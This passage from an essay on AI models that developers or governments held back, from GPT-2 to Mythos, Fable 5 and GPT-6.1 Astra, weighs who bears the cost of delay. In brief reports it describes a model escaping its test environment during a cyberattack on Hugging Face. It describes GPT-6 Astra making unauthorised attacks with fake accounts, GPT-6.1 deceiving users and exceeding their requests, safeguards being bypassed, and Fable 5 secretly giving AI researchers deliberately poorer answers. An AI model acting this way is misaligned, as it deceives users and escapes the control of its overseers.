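Employees at both companies can report suspected breaches of the safety policy. An engineer who thought a pointless six-month delay was causing patients to suffer could complain to colleagues but would have no violation to report, because the delay wouldn't breach either policy. SB 53's whistleblower protections also concern danger to the public from catastrophic risks, and don't cover reports of benefits withheld from the public.

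### Complaints from both sides

People who think these rules reward recklessness can point to the small American fines, the exceptions for rivals and the companies' power to rewrite their own policies. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a round of safety tests three days late, and its new policy extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic sensibly argued that rushed tests were worse, but it didn't need any outsider's approval for the change. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that voluntary commitments "only go so far", after several developers had released models without the safety documents they had promised.

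OpenAI and Anthropic also put their legal commitments in compliance documents separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in one of those two policies probably wouldn't violate SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but misleading the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still violate the law.

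The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and called preventing AI that could have saved people "a form of murder". Almost no legal system would agree. Even Baron, who thinks we should judge harmful omissions by their consequences, would first want to know how many people the same AI would have killed. But Andreessen is right that these AI laws have no procedure for counting deaths caused by delay.

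The laws themselves are less likely to cause much delay. A $1 million fine gives a large developer little reason to postpone a valuable model, and the developer can publish the required report on the day of release. Lawsuits, public anger and government orders probably create more pressure to delay. The European fines are large enough to matter, though a developer can avoid them by complying.

California could collect some of the missing evidence without punishing caution. Large developers already send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state could also ask any developer that holds back a finished model for more than six months to include in that summary an estimate of what people who would have used the model will lose because of the delay.

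## AI models held back, restricted or delayed

No law requires a developer to announce that it has held back a model, so we know about most cases only because the company disclosed them. These cases show who complains about a delay, who approves of it, what the company loses and what people do in the meantime.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce spam and fake news in bulk. Some researchers praised the company for taking misuse seriously. Others accused it of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its claims. That August, two recent graduates published their own model of the same size. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

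OpenAI lost almost no sales by holding back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, because it had nothing to sell yet, but it did lose some credibility. When Anthropic held back a model in 2026, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* dismissed the danger as marketing hype and compared Anthropic's warning to OpenAI's claim about GPT-2.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly because it didn't want to speed up a race between AI companies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By waiting, it gave up the chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI did, though nobody can know whether Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT. The people who would have used Claude in 2022 didn't protest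 the delay, because hardly anyone outside the company knew the model existed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company thought a general release too dangerous. Mythos turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two. A criminal could use such a model to break into a hospital's computers, but the hospital's suppliers could use it to find and fix the flaws first.

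Under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave the model only to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use.

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie, writing on Schneier's blog, thought the decision showed that Anthropic was serious about safety. They also approved of starting with the largest software companies, which could repair widely used programs before attackers caught up. But they criticized Anthropic for publishing its successes without saying how often Mythos raised false alarms. A security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller models that anyone could use. If public models can do most of the same work, withholding Mythos prevents less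 harm than it seems to. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear gain in finding them.

Schneier and Lie also objected that most of the specialists who defend software for medical devices, factories and regional banks had no access to Mythos. That software differs from most of the code that such models learn from, so Mythos would probably find fewer flaws in it unaided, but an attacker who knew the field could guide it to them. If Anthropic overlooked something, the harm would fall on "people who never had a say".

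Banks without access to Mythos were among the loudest to complain. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had the model from the start, and other American banks soon joined them. In late April, Cyprus Mail (2026) carried a report that European banks could expect access within days or weeks. The European Commission was also looking for a way to let European banks test their defences with the model, according to Banking Exchange. But Payment Expert (2026) reported in May that the US government had intervened on national security grounds, and that the testing group still included no European institutions as far as the publication knew.

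Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, supported the restriction even though his bank lost out. He told reporters that everybody was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now, London South East reported. His comment suggests that people may tolerate a delay that hurts them when they accept the reason for it.

The Executive Brief's *UK banks pivot to OpenAI after Anthropic snubs them from Mythos access* reports that HSBC and Lloyds were turning to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, though The Executive Brief is a minor outlet summarising other reports. In July an adviser to the British government called the banks' lack of access to Mythos a wake-up call. Euronext carried the advice that Britain should build relationships with AI companies outside the United States, including in China and France.

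### Widening the circle

Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, in addition to the first 50, but the White House objected in late April. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse. They also feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of Mythos, including at the National Security Agency.

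The worry about misuse had some basis, because a few members of a private online forum got into the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme. The worry about computing power is harder to justify to those left waiting, because it had nothing to do with whether they could be trusted. But limited computing power did make Mythos scarce, unlike the medical model in the earlier examples.

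On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion of Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had already found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

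The announcement did not include the number of flaws fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that in November the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate may be higher, because a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and companies repair a lot of private code without telling the public.

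Slow repairs weaken the case for holding Mythos back. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Restricting Mythos gave defenders a head start, but that doesn't help with any flaw still open when the next such model arrives. Slow repairs also weaken the complaint of some organisations left out, since a company that can't fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from a longer list.

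### The government's block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The public waited about two months for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer limits.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic shuts both models off for everyone |
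| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A company sues the government over the block |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the test on other models, and all of them could write the same code, including its own small and much cheaper Haiku 4.5.

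If that is right, the block prevented almost no harm, because anyone who wanted this help could get it elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

The legal basis was export control law, which usually governs what American companies send abroad. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out two weaknesses in the department's position:

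- The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it covered every foreign national in the world.
- Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Somebody who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer and never the model. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

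The department could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of doing this. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the order had at least a plausible basis on its face. But Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the department, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict the chatbot at all.

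The order quickly made other governments wary of relying on American AI. Two days after it, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is "never a good idea to have one option". The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and it expected more such cases, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Some critics complained that the block kept American security staff from using the models for defence.

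Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, in July. He acknowledged that other departments hadn't reviewed the order but said the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He also pointed out that other AI companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't cooperate. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement. Her colleague Gregory Meeks objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler defended the decision in public, which few officials have to do over a delay, but he faced no reported penalty.

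Fable 5 returned to users with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. It stopped the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

### A request instead of an order

While Fable 5 was unavailable, the government also delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by asking the company to offer it only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, and everyone else got access 13 days later, on 9 July, after government testing.

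OpenAI objected mildly, saying that a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release a model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The waits were of similar length, but the block on Fable 5 brought a lawsuit, criticism in Congress and a warning from a foreign leader. One likely reason is that the government took Fable 5 away from customers who had already started to rely on it, whereas most people waiting for GPT-5.6 had never had it. But the Fable 5 order was also compulsory, unexplained and aimed at foreigners, so the comparison can't show how much of the anger came from the withdrawal itself.

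### Hidden limits and a retired favourite

The earlier dispute over Fable 5's secret limits on AI research began within hours of the launch. Anthropic had disclosed the limits in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's estimate that they were concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The open limits on cybersecurity and biology affected far more people. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called those safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in a post otherwise full of praise.

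The hidden limits drew much harsher criticism. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, found it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way, according to Goldman. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for advanced AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic had argued that the limits avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms of use. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the company admitted in its apology to making "the wrong tradeoff", but kept the limits in a visible form.

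A secret limit can also do harm that an open refusal doesn't. If Fable 5 refuses to help an engineer find a bug, she is no worse off and can try another model. If it gives her a deliberately poor answer, she may pay for it, trust it and spend a week on the wrong repair. It would then be hard to say that Anthropic had merely failed to help her, because the answer it had made worse on purpose caused the harm.

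Users protested when OpenAI took GPT-4o away in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts that used the protest's hashtag. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% expressed dependence on it for work. One user called choosing whom to talk to "a basic right that you took away".

In the same study, posts about losing a choice were more likely than other posts to make demands about rights (28% compared with 15%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 52%. Complaints about losing a friend showed no such clear pattern. This fits the idea that people judge a withdrawal as something done to them. But the sample is small and consists of people angry enough to join a protest, and people who write "forced" may simply be more likely to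 write about rights as well.

OpenAI gave way within days the first time, but not when it retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, on a date it had announced in advance. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. A petition gathered over 22,000 signatures and a few subscribers cancelled, according to Gizmochina (2026), but OpenAI could afford the lost subscriptions.

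By then families were suing OpenAI over deaths that they blamed on GPT-4o. Some of the model's admirers complained that its replacement had extra safeguards that discouraged users from forming a relationship with it. People therefore blamed OpenAI both for releasing GPT-4o and for taking it away, because of much the same behaviour. The people who would have used Claude in 2022 may have lost more than GPT-4o's last users did, since they had no comparable chatbot to turn to, but they had nothing to compare their situation with and nobody to be angry at.

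### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had recently escaped from its test environment. That incident involved a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

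OpenAI described the costs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- It stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage, called reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results.
- Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August.
- Much of the work on Astra remained paused until staff could move it to more secure systems.
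- New monitoring used extra computing power, equal to about 20% of what the monitored models themselves used to produce their answers. For every $100 million of that computing, monitoring would add about $20 million.

The company summed this up as "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no monetary total. According to Fortune (2026), it had never before paused development for safety reasons.

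Most outside pressure on OpenAI was for more caution. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Slowing down may have been a way for OpenAI to limit blame for harm that had already happened. Customers lost little that they could see, because they had never used Astra and OpenAI released a version of it, GPT-6 Astra, by late September.

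### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who runs the company's safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond users' requests without checking with them. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

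In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reported that within a day of OpenAI's decision to scrap the model, users were promising to switch to Anthropic and there were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but was worried that it was OpenAI's to make. He argued that a company earns more when it has the best model on the market, and that even if OpenAI kept behaving well, competitors might use the delay to get ahead. He wanted governments to assess powerful models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

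Schneier and Lie had made the same argument about Mythos. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a fair and open process set out in law. The Fable 5 block shows why the process matters. A government overruled a company through a secret letter, without consulting other departments, and reversed itself in less than three weeks. Moving the decision to officials could also bring in the defensive habits that critics see at the FDA.

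Holding back GPT-6.1 didn't leave users with a safe alternative. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks, such as using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The public was therefore safer without GPT-6.1 only if it was less safe than GPT-6, as OpenAI's reasons for holding it back suggest.

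Those who went without GPT-6.1 didn't wait long, because OpenAI worked on the faults in the same underlying model and released it as GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place in a widely followed ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra second. OpenAI might have ranked second even if it had released GPT-6.1, and nobody has published figures on how many customers left. In the same week that Fable 5.2 took the lead, OpenAI limited its specialist cybersecurity model to vetted users.

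### Keeping back discoveries

By December 2026, developers were holding back discoveries as well as models. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, and reported them to the US government. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

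The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She pointed out that nobody can assume discoveries of weaknesses in encryption will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Suppose an encryption method takes five years to replace everywhere, and a hostile government will find its weakness in three. If defenders find the weakness today and start replacing the method, people are exposed for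 two years, but a pause that delays their discovery by a year increases that to three.

Her argument is stronger against a pause than against keeping the details private for a while. The people who maintain an encryption method can start replacing it before the public learns exactly how to break it. But they have to know that it needs replacing, so restricting the findings too tightly could have the same effect as not making them. Anyone whose bank still uses a weak method is a statistical victim of the delay and has no way of finding out.

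### Who punishes a delay

The table sets out how long people went without each model and what holding it back is known to have cost the developer.

| Model | How long people waited | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 | 9 months | Some loss of credibility |
| First Claude | About a year | ChatGPT reached the public first |
| Mythos Preview | About 2 months, until the public got Fable 5 | Some banks turned to OpenAI |
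| Fable 5 during the government's block | 19 days | Anthropic couldn't offer its best public model, and foreign governments looked for alternatives |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days for most users | None known |
| GPT-4o | Retired for good in February 2026 | A few cancelled subscriptions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released, with a successor in mid-November | Threats to switch and uneasy investors |

In these cases customers, rivals and investors punished delay, usually within days or weeks. The first lawsuit blaming GPT-4o for a death, by contrast, came 15 months after the model's launch. No court or regulator penalised any of these developers for holding a model back. There is little evidence of how much money the developers lost, because users who promise to leave may stay, and none of the companies has published what a delay cost it in sales.

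A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable 5 block eleven days after losing access, but it sued the government, not Anthropic. It argued that the Commerce Department had no authority to impose the block. A win would have limited what officials can take away from customers, but would not have required Anthropic to offer them anything. Apple's $250 million settlement over its delayed version of Siri was for misleading advertisements, not for the delay itself.

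Mythos is a more serious exception to the pattern of companies suffering commercially for holding models back. While Anthropic was turning organisations away, it was considering raising money at a valuation of about $900 billion, partly to pay for enough computing power to run Mythos widely. The restriction evidently didn't put investors off. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell can even serve as advertising, and critics accused OpenAI of using GPT-2 this way.

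The difference seems to depend on whether people have an alternative. British banks could turn to OpenAI because it also offered a cybersecurity model, and users annoyed about GPT-6.1 could switch to Anthropic. When only one company has a useful model, its customers can complain but can't easily leave. Companies therefore lose the fewest customers over a delay when people have no substitute, which is also when the delay is likely to harm those people most. Justice Evans made a similar point about Gilead's patients.

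This record leaves out decisions that never became public, so it probably makes delay look more heavily punished than it usually is. Users can't complain about a useful model if they don't know a company shelved it, and investors may never learn what they lost. Google's alleged refusal to release LaMDA in 2021 received renewed attention mainly through Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI. Rivals can still win customers from a company that waits, even if nobody knows it was waiting, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT.
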